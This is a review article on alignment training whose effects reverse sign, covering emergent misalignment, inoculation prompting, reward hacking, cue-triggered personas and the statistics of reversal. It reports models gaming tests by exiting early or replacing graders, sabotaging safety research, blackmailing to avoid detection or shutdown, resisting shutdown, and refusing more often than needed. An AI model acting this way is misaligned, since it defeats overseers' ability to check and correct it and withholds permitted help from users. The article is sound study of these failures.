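Training a model to refuse dangerous requests might also make it act against ordinary users. *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, a November 2026 post by simeon_c on the forum LessWrong, argues that this has already happened. The post claims that guardrails against misuse led an AI system to defy the author's cofounder. simeon_c argues that making a model resist every attempt to get forbidden help with cyberattacks also makes it hostile towards harmless work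 on related subjects.

This is a conjecture, because a single incident can't show what the same model would have done without the guardrails. simeon_c proposes giving models a series of prompts that range from nearly about cyberattacks to clearly unrelated, and predicts more misbehavior near the forbidden subject. Even if that happened, something else about security work might be the cause. A second proposed experiment would separate these explanations better by comparing models with full and reduced guardrails on the same prompts, with and without external filters. The post reports no results from either experiment, yet it favors removing most cybersecurity safeguards, which would need much stronger evidence.

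## Can training that permits bad behavior produce better behavior later?

Asking a model for bad behavior during training can make it behave better once developers remove the request. This is a sign reversal in the opposite direction, because the request can worsen behavior during training but improve it in deployment. Researchers developed the technique to prevent emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behavior.

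### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues described the problem in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned language models on examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. Afterwards the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled programming tasks. Most later experiments use the same eight open-ended questions, one of which asks how to make money quickly.

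In one control experiment, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. In another, the training data contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Those models did not become misaligned in the original tests either. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request gives the assistant an innocent reason to write insecure code, so the model doesn't have to infer that the assistant is malicious.

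Harmless training data can also cause emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) produced it in GPT-4.1 by training the model to express unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues turned the idea of an innocent explanation into a general method, as did Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. The method has four steps:

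1. Collect training examples that show an unwanted behavior, often together with a useful skill.
2. Add an instruction to each prompt that asks for the unwanted behavior. It can go in the user's message or in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation.
3. Fine-tune the model on the original responses, without changing them.
4. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

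In the simplest demonstration, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training prompt included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" similarly removed most of the emergent misalignment from three data sets, including one with insecure code. The models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, perhaps because the prompt described general malice and not the coding flaw.

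Wichers and colleagues tested the method on four unwanted behaviors. In one experiment, a small model was trained on programs written to pass a single visible test and fail on other inputs. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before, although it had trained only on incorrect ones. In another experiment, a model learned to score restaurant reviews from data in which only reviews mentioning ambiance were positive. The test data reversed this pattern, much as Colored MNIST reverses its colors. Telling the model during training to give higher scores to reviews mentioning ambiance prevented most of the accuracy loss that relying on this pattern would have caused.

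Small changes in the wording of an instruction can greatly change its effect. Telling a model during training to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced its tendency to agree with wrong answers far more than telling it to "respond" that way.

Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt makes the unwanted behavior less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the model to change in general. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates the idea. Let the probability of a behavior be

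p = σ(g + c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here g is the model's general tendency towards the behavior, and c is an extra tendency that applies only when the training prompt is present. Suppose g starts at −4, so the behavior appears in 2% of responses, and training continues until it appears in 95%. The sum g + c must reach 2.94. Each training step changes g and c by the same amount, because both affect the sum equally.

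Without a training prompt, g has to rise to 2.94, and the behavior then appears in 95% of responses everywhere. If a prompt asks for the behavior, so that c starts at 6, the sum of g and c starts at 2 and has to rise by only 0.94 to reach 2.94. Half of that increase goes to g, which ends at −3.53. When the prompt is removed, the behavior appears in only 3% of responses.

If this account is right, prompts that bring out more of the behavior before training should protect better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how much a prompt brought out the behavior and how well it protected in four of five cases. The fifth case is harder to explain because the prompts still protected the model, even though none of them brought out any cheating before training.

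### The conditionalization objection

A prompt that has nothing to do with the behavior could also appear to protect a model. In the calculation, c would start at 0 for such a prompt and the sum would have to rise by 6.94. Half of that rise would still go to c, leaving g at −0.53 and the behavior at 37% without the prompt, down from 95%. In this effect, which researchers call conditionalization, a fixed training prompt ties whatever the model learns, good or bad, to that prompt's presence. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites evidence that conditionalization accounts for part of the benefit of inoculation.

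Rewording the prompt for each training example provides a test. If no single wording appears often enough for the model to attach much to it, nearly all the change has to go to g. The calculation then gives these rates without the prompt:

| Training prompt | Unwanted behavior that the prompt asks for | Wanted behavior that the prompt doesn't mention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| One fixed prompt | 3% | 37% |
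| Many rewordings | 4% | 95% |

Real models have behaved this way only in some cases. When researchers trained a model on answers that were both in French and playful, a fixed prompt asking for playfulness suppressed both traits. Replacing it with thousands of rewordings restored most of the French and only a little of the playfulness. But in most of the seven setups, the unwanted behavior returned as well. With insecure code, rewording removed all protection against emergent misalignment. Training with one generic system prompt and testing with another also reduced misalignment, even without inoculation. These experiments used one training run per condition, so small differences between conditions mean little.

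Conditionalization can't be the whole explanation. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo prompt that closely resembled an effective one but didn't mention the flaw in the code, and it failed to prevent emergent misalignment. In Wichers and colleagues' coding experiment, four unrelated instructions also worked much worse than prompts that asked for cheating. The meaning of the prompt therefore matters, but comparing a fixed training prompt with no prompt will tend to overstate how much it matters.

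### Permission to cheat in reinforcement learning

Reward hacking occurs in reinforcement learning when a model earns rewards by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of solving the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied its consequences in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its own models. They first used synthetic documents to teach a model about possible cheats, then rewarded it for passing tests.

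As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged safety research. In one test, the model learns that its company may install a system to detect misaligned AI, and that it could use blackmail to prevent this.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried to repair the model with safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment fell to zero in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests of the model as an agent. Safety training still helped in the agent tests, but its effect attenuated, and a developer who looked only at chat would have thought the problem was solved.

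Changing the prompt during reinforcement learning worked better. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but broad misalignment was 75% to 90% lower in tests without this permission. MacDiarmid and colleagues think this happens because models learn from pretraining text to associate cheating with bad character, and permission breaks this link.

The timing of the permission also seems to matter. In another experiment, the researchers added permission to the prompts of completed attempts, then fine-tuned a model on the result. The model was still misaligned, especially in agent tests. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic has since used inoculation prompting in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

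In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They gave it 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by returning the expected outputs directly. Across five training runs, models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned, while those that learned to cheat with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

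Other results are less favorable. Jose and Stastny note that an earlier replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation. Results also vary on whether cheating itself persists, as opposed to whether it spreads to other misbehavior. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters cheated in nearly 100% of attempts with the training prompt and almost never without it. In a different coding benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to replace the function that graded its work, and cheated on 79% of test problems without any countermeasure. Inoculation reduced the cheating in some runs, but in others the model cheated almost all the time. The prompt that was most effective at preventing cheating also reduced coding performance the most.

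Learning to cheat doesn't always make a model broadly misaligned. Two larger open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, learned many different cheats in reinforcement learning and used some of them on new tasks. They showed essentially no other misbehavior, although both became broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples. Unlike MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, they had not been trained on documents about cheating beforehand, which may explain part of the difference.

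In the same experiments, the researchers added a prompt partway through training that called cheating unsafe and completely unacceptable. Cheating fell briefly and then rose again, but broad misalignment stayed near zero, even though the models were now defying their instructions when they cheated. The result doesn't show what prohibition would do in a model whose cheating already leads to broad misalignment.

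### Misalignment that a cue brings back

Dubiński and colleagues use the term conditional misalignment for misbehavior that appears only when the prompt shares features with the training data. They found it after three common remedies for emergent misalignment: adding ordinary data, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting.

After training on insecure code mixed with helpful and harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When a system prompt told the models to fill in a code-like template, the rates on the same questions were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, with only 20% insecure code in the training data.

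This is a hidden failure, but it doesn't prove a sign reversal. For a reversal, the mixed data would have to produce more misalignment under the template than insecure code alone, but on average the rate rose with the share of insecure code. This pattern didn't always hold for individual questions. When offered a single wish, GPT-4o models trained on an intermediate share of insecure code gave more misaligned answers than those trained on a larger share, so adding good data could make the model worse on that question.

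Training on good examples afterwards left much less misalignment. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the template, still about ten times its rate without it.

The inoculated models responded to a wider range of cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt about a malicious, evil assistant. The model later gave misaligned answers even when prompted to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI." The same prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

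Dubiński and colleagues found their clearest sign reversal with a different data set. It contains 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 whose answers match details of Adolf Hitler's life without naming him. Those 90 examples share an unusual formatting instruction. A model trained on this data may claim to be Hitler when a question includes that instruction. They inoculated GPT-4.1 with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and then asked for its name, using the same format.

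| System prompt in the test | Claims to be Hitler, trained without inoculation | Claims to be Hitler, trained with inoculation | Effect of inoculation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | Almost 0% | About +31 |
| The inoculation prompt | 0% | Nearly 100% | About −100 |

Inoculation makes behavior worse under the prompt used in training and better without it. The figures exclude one of ten inoculated models, in which inoculation failed to suppress the persona. The evidence for a reversal is weaker on the standard questions. Inoculation lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 11% to 6% without a system prompt, and the rate in inoculated models was 13% with the inoculation prompt. But the rate in models without inoculation also varied with the system prompt, from 3% to 19%.

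The sign in deployment therefore depends on how often users' prompts contain the cue. If a fraction q of these name questions came with the inoculation prompt and the rest with no system prompt, the average effect would be

effect = 31(1 − q) − 100q = 31 − 131q

Inoculation would do more harm than good once q exceeded about 24%. Users are unlikely to type the exact prompt that often, but related wording can have a similar effect. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought back the persona in some models, even though it prohibits this. With another inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases had this effect.

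Changing how the training data are produced can weaken such cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. Under that prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 21.6% of the time after learning from another model's answers, and 11.6% after learning from its own. The rate fell from 18.4% to 2.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1 but hardly changed for Qwen3-32B. Including the written reasoning behind the answers also helped. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model learned from its own attempts and reasoned before answering, so both may have contributed to their better results.

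### How often the cue reverses the effect

A cue that brings back bad behavior reverses the effect of inoculation only if the inoculated model behaves worse when given the cue than a model trained without inoculation. Wichers and colleagues made this comparison by asking their models for the unwanted behavior after training. Inoculation increased compliance with these requests in two of six models. In the experiment on hostile replies to internet posts, inoculation made the model less hostile even when the prompt asked for hostility.

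Africa and Holmes made a broader comparison with three newer models. They used the training prompt and close variations of it to test a version of inoculation that also adds clean examples. The figures show unwanted behavior first without this treatment, then with it.

| Behavior under the training prompt | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 | OLMo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers after training on cheating | 30.4% → 14.7% | 12.7% → 7.5% | 0.0% → 4.0% |
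| Programs written only to pass the tests | 96.1% → 75.6% | 97.5% → 80.1% | 93.6% → 80.9% |
| Agreement with a user's wrong answer | 73.2% → 50.3% | Not compared | 22.5% → 32.9% |
| Harassment score, out of 100 | 60.2 → 25.4 | 59.2 → 24.8 | 81.8 → 26.4 |

The treatment reduced the unwanted behavior in nine of the 11 comparisons, and both exceptions involved OLMo. The clean examples may account for some of the reduction. Still, a cue can make an inoculated model appear badly behaved even when ordinary training would have made its behavior worse.

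Africa and Holmes also tried to prevent users from entering the cue. They added a new token, or vocabulary item, to the model and trained it to represent the unwanted behavior, using about 1,000 pairs of good and bad answers. This step changed only the numbers representing the token. They then used the token as the inoculation prompt and deleted it before deployment, so no text a user types can produce it.

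In tests on harmful advice and unusual tastes, models inoculated with an English prompt gave misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time when someone typed that prompt. With the deleted token, the rate was at most 8%. The method failed for harassment and for agreement with wrong answers. An attacker with access to the model's parameters could find text that restored much of the harmful advice in Gemma and some of it in OLMo, so the bad behavior was still in the model but harder to trigger.

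### Permission given before post-training

Developers might prefer to inoculate a model once, before training that could corrupt it. Jose and Stastny tried this with about 56,000 synthetic documents that describe reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training environments. After training on them, Llama 3.3 expressed approval of reward hacking when questioned, even under pressure to change its answer. It then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning.

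The documents made the outcome worse. On an average of ten misalignment measures, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without documents or permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had no effect, all four would score higher than all five about once in 126 times. Part of the harm appeared in the test with the monitoring system before any reinforcement learning, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out.

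The same message had opposite effects in the prompt and in the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing link between cheating and misalignment instead of breaking it. Creating a new association may be easier than replacing an old one. When documents tied cheating to particular ethical views, models that later learned to cheat did adopt those views, as intended.

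O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had more success with an invented "quarantine" token. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters on documents describing AI systems that may behave badly when the token is present but behave well otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with the token in the system prompt. Without the token, 21% of its answers to new advice questions were misaligned, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same system prompts but not trained on the documents. In broader tests, the rates were 17% and 41%.

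Ordinary inoculation prompting did better than the documents on the advice questions and about as well in the broader tests. The documents worked best at 300 million tokens, and misalignment rose again at 1.8 billion. The same recipe did not work in a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results in a 550-billion-parameter model.

The token also did not completely contain the bad behavior. Telling the model in plain English that it was in "quarantine mode" raised misaligned advice from 21% to 51%. The comparison model had a similar rate, 49%, but it answered without that cue, so the figures show that the bad behavior leaked, not that the sign reversed.

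Earlier training on good behavior can backfire too. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 on correct financial or medical advice either before or after fine-tuning it on risky financial advice. Correct advice given after the risky advice nearly restored the model's original behavior, but correct advice given first left the model more misaligned than the risky advice alone did. In the same setting, first training the model to recognize its own writing reduced misalignment, even though that training contained no advice.

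## How often does the sign flip?

To estimate how often the sign flips, researchers have to apply one intervention and measure its effect in many environments, including those where nobody expects harm. The best count so far comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which compared a trained model with an equal-compute baseline on 53 evaluations. The trained model did better on 44, so the sign flipped on at most nine.

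### The count from OpenAI

The training targeted 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. A language model wrote conversations that test these traits in 12 domains, from medicine to music, along with criteria for grading the answers. In one conversation, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes, which would require a risky software update. These conversations made up 5% of the trained model's reinforcement learning data, and the rest was standard. The baseline received only standard data.

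On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 40.6 to 60.7 out of 100. The next table shows results on evaluations that researchers developed independently of these conversations.

| Training and evaluations | Improved | Significant gains | Significant losses | Average effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All domains, all outside evaluations | 44 of 53 | 30 | 3 | +9.1 |
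| All domains, evaluations with real user data | 14 of 16 | Not reported | Not reported | +3.6 |
| Health conversations only | 17 of 19 | 14 | 1 | +11.3 |

Jagadeesh and colleagues don't name the three evaluations with significant losses. None of the ten internal evaluations on health and mental health got significantly worse, so the three are probably tests of alignment or safety. Some of the losses could also be due to chance. The correction for multiple comparisons limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. If that limit is the usual 5%, one or two of the 33 could be false positives.

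The 53 evaluations include the 16 with real user data. Scores improved on 30 of the other 37, by an average of about 11.5 points. The sign was therefore about as stable on real data as elsewhere, but the effect was a third as large. This looks like attenuation, though scores on different evaluations aren't strictly comparable.

In the health-only experiment, the 5% of special data was all health conversations, and none of the evaluations involved health. In a coding test with impossible tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, the score for honest behavior rose from 13.6 to 40.0. Results on one of the 19 evaluations got significantly worse, and again the paper doesn't name it. The 19 evaluations also overlap, since several test for cheating in code.

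The benefit depended on the reward. With the original reward, the model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations, but it improved significantly on none when Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead.

Hostile prompts didn't reverse the effect either. On five health evaluations, the trained model scored 6 points above the baseline with an ordinary prompt. With a prompt that steered both models towards bad medical advice, the gap grew to about 19 points. In some inoculated models, by contrast, a cue from training turned a benefit into harm.

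Part of the improvement came from refusing more often. The refusal rate on alignment evaluations rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. To check whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only responses where neither model refused. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 11.0 points. But seven of the 20 test the trained traits themselves, and the average gain on the other 13 was 6.1 points. On two of those 13, a test of scheming and a test of deceptive reasoning, the difference was close to zero (+0.2 and −0.3). Excluding refusals may also exclude the hardest prompts, so these figures don't show exactly how much of the improvement was unrelated to refusals.

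### Training on near-copies of a test

The OpenAI data were deliberately broad, while Anthropic tried narrow data resembling its test scenarios. In the test, a model has a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always behaved well. This lowered the misbehavior rate on the test only from 22% to 15%.

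The answers in the training data mattered more than the scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues generated new answers with an added instruction, for example to be transparent and respect established rules, then removed the instruction before training. These answers more often discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the unethical option. Training on the best set lowered misbehavior to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data.

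However, training on near-copies did not reduce misbehavior in automated audits that covered other situations. The model got no worse there, so this is a failure to transfer rather than a sign reversal. But after such training, developers can no longer take a low rate of misbehavior on the test as evidence that the model will behave well elsewhere.

Training on another data set did transfer. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice, and the assistant itself has no decision to make. On the original test, Kutasov and colleagues got the same result with 3 million tokens of these conversations as with 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the model also did better in the audits. The result again depended on the quality of the answers. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes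 how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

Kutasov and colleagues report similar behavior in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies of the test, almost never used blackmail in it. In situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had different safety training. The two models also differ in other ways, and neither comparison shows how Sonnet 4.5 would have behaved without the near-copies.

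Weak transfer seems to remain common. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Here too, the training fails to improve behavior in new contexts rather than making it worse.

### An automated search for training methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested far more interventions. They had AI agents invent and test 1,601 training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each failure, the agents tried to raise a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The measure of success on a benchmark was

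closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

where 1 is a perfect score. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap. The total is the geometric mean of the closed fractions, and it drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The search therefore rejects every method that changes sign among the benchmarks it can see.

For all ten failures, the method with the highest total also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But most of these methods were the best of roughly 150 attempts, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary method transfers.

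Reversals were much more common when the agents could see only one benchmark. In an experiment on prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was selected for. Of three other benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% and 69.4% of it on the others. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three teams of agents working on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. They tested each team's winner on three refusal benchmarks that the team hadn't seen. For each winner, one score rose, two fell, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero.

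The next table combines these counts with the results of Xi and colleagues, who trained agents in one text environment and tested them in four others.

| Training | Tests outside training | Worse than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Jagadeesh and colleagues, all domains | 53 | At most 9 |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues, health only | 19 | At most 2 |
| Chen and colleagues, winners on several benchmarks | 10 | 0 |
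| Chen and colleagues, winners on one benchmark | 12 | 7 |
| Xi and colleagues, one text environment | 40 | 12 |

The rates range from zero to more than half, so no single figure describes how often the effect of training changes sign. They also measure slightly different things, because only Jagadeesh and colleagues used an equal-compute baseline, while the others compared each model with its state before training. Many of the declines were small, and some are probably noise.

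### The spread of effects

The average effect of an intervention doesn't determine how often it does harm. The variation between environments matters just as much. Suppose that the true effects across environments follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The probability that the effect in a new environment is negative is then

P(effect < 0) = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The formula follows from measuring each effect by its distance from the mean in units of s, which puts zero at −m/s.

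| Mean divided by spread | Chance of a negative effect |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0 | 50% |

An intervention with a mean effect of +10 and a spread of 10 does harm as often as one with a mean of +1 and a spread of 1. Mathur and VanderWeele (2019), in *New Metrics for Meta-Analyses of Heterogeneous Effects*, recommend that researchers who combine many studies report the share of harmful effects alongside the average. The share of effects below any threshold q, including zero, is Φ((q − m)/s), where m is the mean and s is the spread.

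The OpenAI results allow a rough estimate of s. If nine of 53 effects were negative, or 17%, the mean was about 0.95 times the spread. With a mean of 9.1 points, the spread of the measured effects would be about 9.5. Part of that is measurement error. In the health-only experiment, a gain of 3.7 points on one evaluation had a p-value of 0.27, which implies a standard error of about 3.4 points. The variances of the true effects and the errors add up, so if this error is typical,

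s = √(9.5² − 3.4²) ≈ 8.9

and the chance of a negative true effect is Φ(−9.1/8.9), or about 15%. The chance of a loss greater than 5 points is about 6%.

With this standard error, an effect must exceed about 6.7 points in either direction to be significant. Under the same assumptions, about 32 of the 53 evaluations should show significant gains and about three should show significant losses, close to the actual 30 and three. This agreement doesn't prove that the effects are normally distributed, but it suggests that ordinary variation between environments would produce about three significant losses.

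The formula works badly when harm is rare but extreme. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment with the Hitler persona, inoculation helped when the training prompt was absent but did great harm when it was present. Tests that never include the prompt would show a benefit with little spread, so the formula would predict almost no reversals.

### Errors that look like reversals

Even if an effect has the same sign everywhere, some measurements will have the wrong sign. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a Type S (sign) error. If the true effect is +1 point and the standard error is 2 points, the estimate is negative with probability Φ(−1/2), or 31%.

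Looking only at significant results reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. To be significant at the 5% level, the estimate must be above +3.92 or below −3.92:

- P(estimate > 3.92) = 1 − Φ(1.46) ≈ 7.2%
- P(estimate < −3.92) = Φ(−2.46) ≈ 0.7%

About 8% of such experiments give a significant result, and about 9% of those results have the wrong sign. The significant estimates are also nearly five times too large on average, because a smaller estimate couldn't have reached significance. So when a small experiment finds a large, significant reversal, the true effect may be a small benefit.

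A claim of sign reversal depends on two estimates, and errors in either can produce a false reversal. If the true effect is +1 in both environments and both standard errors are 2, about 21% of experiments (0.69 × 0.31) would give a positive estimate in training and a negative one in the new environment. Errors can also hide a real reversal, since a true effect of −1 gives a positive estimate 31% of the time.

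One result from Chen and colleagues may be a sign reversal. They used an automated auditor to rate the dishonesty of models trained with methods from different parts of the ranking. One deception method near the bottom had improved scores on every benchmark used in the search, but its dishonesty score in the audit was 8.1 out of 10, significantly worse than the untrained model's 7.5. However, the benchmark gains were barely above zero, so the method may never have worked.

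Most of the studies discussed here calculate the standard error from variation between test questions or attempts. This leaves out differences between training runs, which can give two models different scores even when their data and settings are identical. Jagadeesh and colleagues compare one trained model with one baseline on all 53 evaluations, so an unusually good or bad run would shift many of the results together. Still, errors of a few points do not explain the largest reversals, such as the robot corrector's loss of 22.3 points.

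### A comparison with development programs

Economists have a longer record of testing the same kind of intervention in different places. *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) collected results on 20 types of development program, such as cash transfers and deworming. For the median combination of program and outcome, an inference about the effect in another study would have the correct sign about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

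By comparison, if 15% of an intervention's effects are negative, its effects in two randomly chosen environments have the same sign about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). The OpenAI intervention therefore seems to transfer more reliably than a typical development program. The comparison is loose because two programs with the same name may differ in content, staff and budget, while a released model has the same parameters everywhere.

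Vivalt also found smaller effects in government-run programs than in those run by academics or charities. The much smaller gain on real user data in the OpenAI study is similar, since both interventions did less under more ordinary conditions.

### Which results become public

The published record could make reversals look rarer or more common than they are. Developers have an incentive to report methods that work, and they often discard harmful ones before anyone else sees them. For example, Chen and colleagues also had an AI agent train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 against all ten failures at once. Because fixing one failure can worsen another, they rejected any method that made one of the ten significantly worse. This is good practice, but a count based only on the final method would include no such reversals.

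Critics of a method have an incentive to report sign reversals, because a safety measure that backfires is more surprising than one that does nothing. They may also choose tests that the method fails, as Li and Zhao did for the hardest attacks in *The Autonomy Tax*.

Studies that find no effect in a new environment are probably the least likely to be published, which also distorts the rate. Suppose 100 of 200 interventions help in a new environment, 80 do nothing and 20 do harm, so the true rate of harm is 10%. If researchers publish half of the successes, half of the reversals and a tenth of the null results, 10 of 68 published studies show harm, or 15%. If they publish only a tenth of the reversals, the rate is 2 in 60, or 3%.

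A study that reports every evaluation, including those that got worse, avoids much of this problem. Jagadeesh and colleagues come close, but they report only how many evaluations got worse, not which ones, so readers can't tell whether the losses share a cause.

### Evaluation suites and deployment

Even a complete count would describe only the environments someone chose to test. The formula for the share of negative effects treats environments as random draws, but developers build evaluations around failures they already know about. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures in the field of the automated-researcher study may be too rare or new to have a benchmark. It also notes that the study checked only a few abilities, so the accepted methods may have damaged others.

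Alignment evaluations also tend to be difficult on purpose. They pressure a model to lie, cheat or help with something harmful, and a model that often fails before training has a lot of room to improve. There is much less room on ordinary requests, where the same change in behavior may make the model worse. In everyday conversations, the OpenAI training raised the refusal rate from 1.5% to 2.7%, and some of the additional refusals may be unnecessary.

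A simple count gives each evaluation the same weight, regardless of how often its situation occurs in use. If training helps in rare high-risk conversations and does slight harm in everyday ones, the average effect in deployment can be negative even though nine out of ten evaluations improved. The same change in the mix of cases reversed the effect on the refund model.

A developer might still accept the trade, because a serious failure in a high-risk conversation can matter far more than a slightly worse everyday answer. To decide, the developer has to weigh each outcome by how often it happens and how severe it is, which a count of improved benchmarks doesn't do.

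## What predicts a reversal before it happens?

Nobody has yet shown that a measurement can predict which alignment interventions will reverse in a new environment. The closest results are forecasts of the harm that a fine-tuning dataset will cause. Most other candidates predict the size of an effect, or where it will be strongest, but not its sign.

A forecast also has to do better than always predicting "no reversal". In OpenAI's study, 44 of 53 evaluations improved, so that rule would have been right at least 83% of the time. A useful predictor has to identify reversals in models and data that weren't used to build it.

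### Forecasts from the training data

People find it hard to predict side effects by reading training data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite a data set for business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, an effect discovered only after release. They used an automated search to build 6,575 small data sets that each increase one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers read samples from 64 of these and guessed which behavior each data set would increase.

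In 63% of trials, the researchers named a behavior that the data produced, compared with 50% for random guessing, which scores this high because most of the data sets produce several of the behaviors. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86%. However, about 67% of the data sets made models resist shutdown, so always giving that answer would have beaten the researchers. When only the behavior that the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The effects of ordinary data may be easier to predict, because the search favored data sets whose effects other AI models failed to predict.

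Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on new cases in *Alignment Forecasting*. Their system estimates how likely it is that fine-tuning a model on a particular dataset will increase a specific failure, such as deception, by more than harmless fine-tuning does. An AI agent reads the data and scores how coherently and broadly the data pushes towards misbehavior. A logistic regression combines these scores with how often the failure arises in other fine-tuned models and how often the model already shows it.

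The test covered 426 combinations of model, data set and failure, and the regression had not been fitted to any of these models or data sets. Given one case in which the failure increased and one in which it didn't, the system assigned the higher probability to the case with the increase 80% of the time. Advanced language models that were asked directly for a forecast scored between 48% and 65%, where 50% is chance.

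This is good evidence that harm from fine-tuning is partly predictable, but it does not show that reversals are. The system does not distinguish improvement from no change. Of the 32 data sets in the benchmark, 20 contained deliberately bad answers, and none was designed to make a model safer. Chen, Lee and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to filter real conversation data, models usually chose fewer bad answers, but an open-ended audit showed no clear benefit.

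In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied direct preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. They compared the two sets of responses using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They predicted that features more common in the preferred responses would become more common after training, and that features more common in the rejected responses would become less common.

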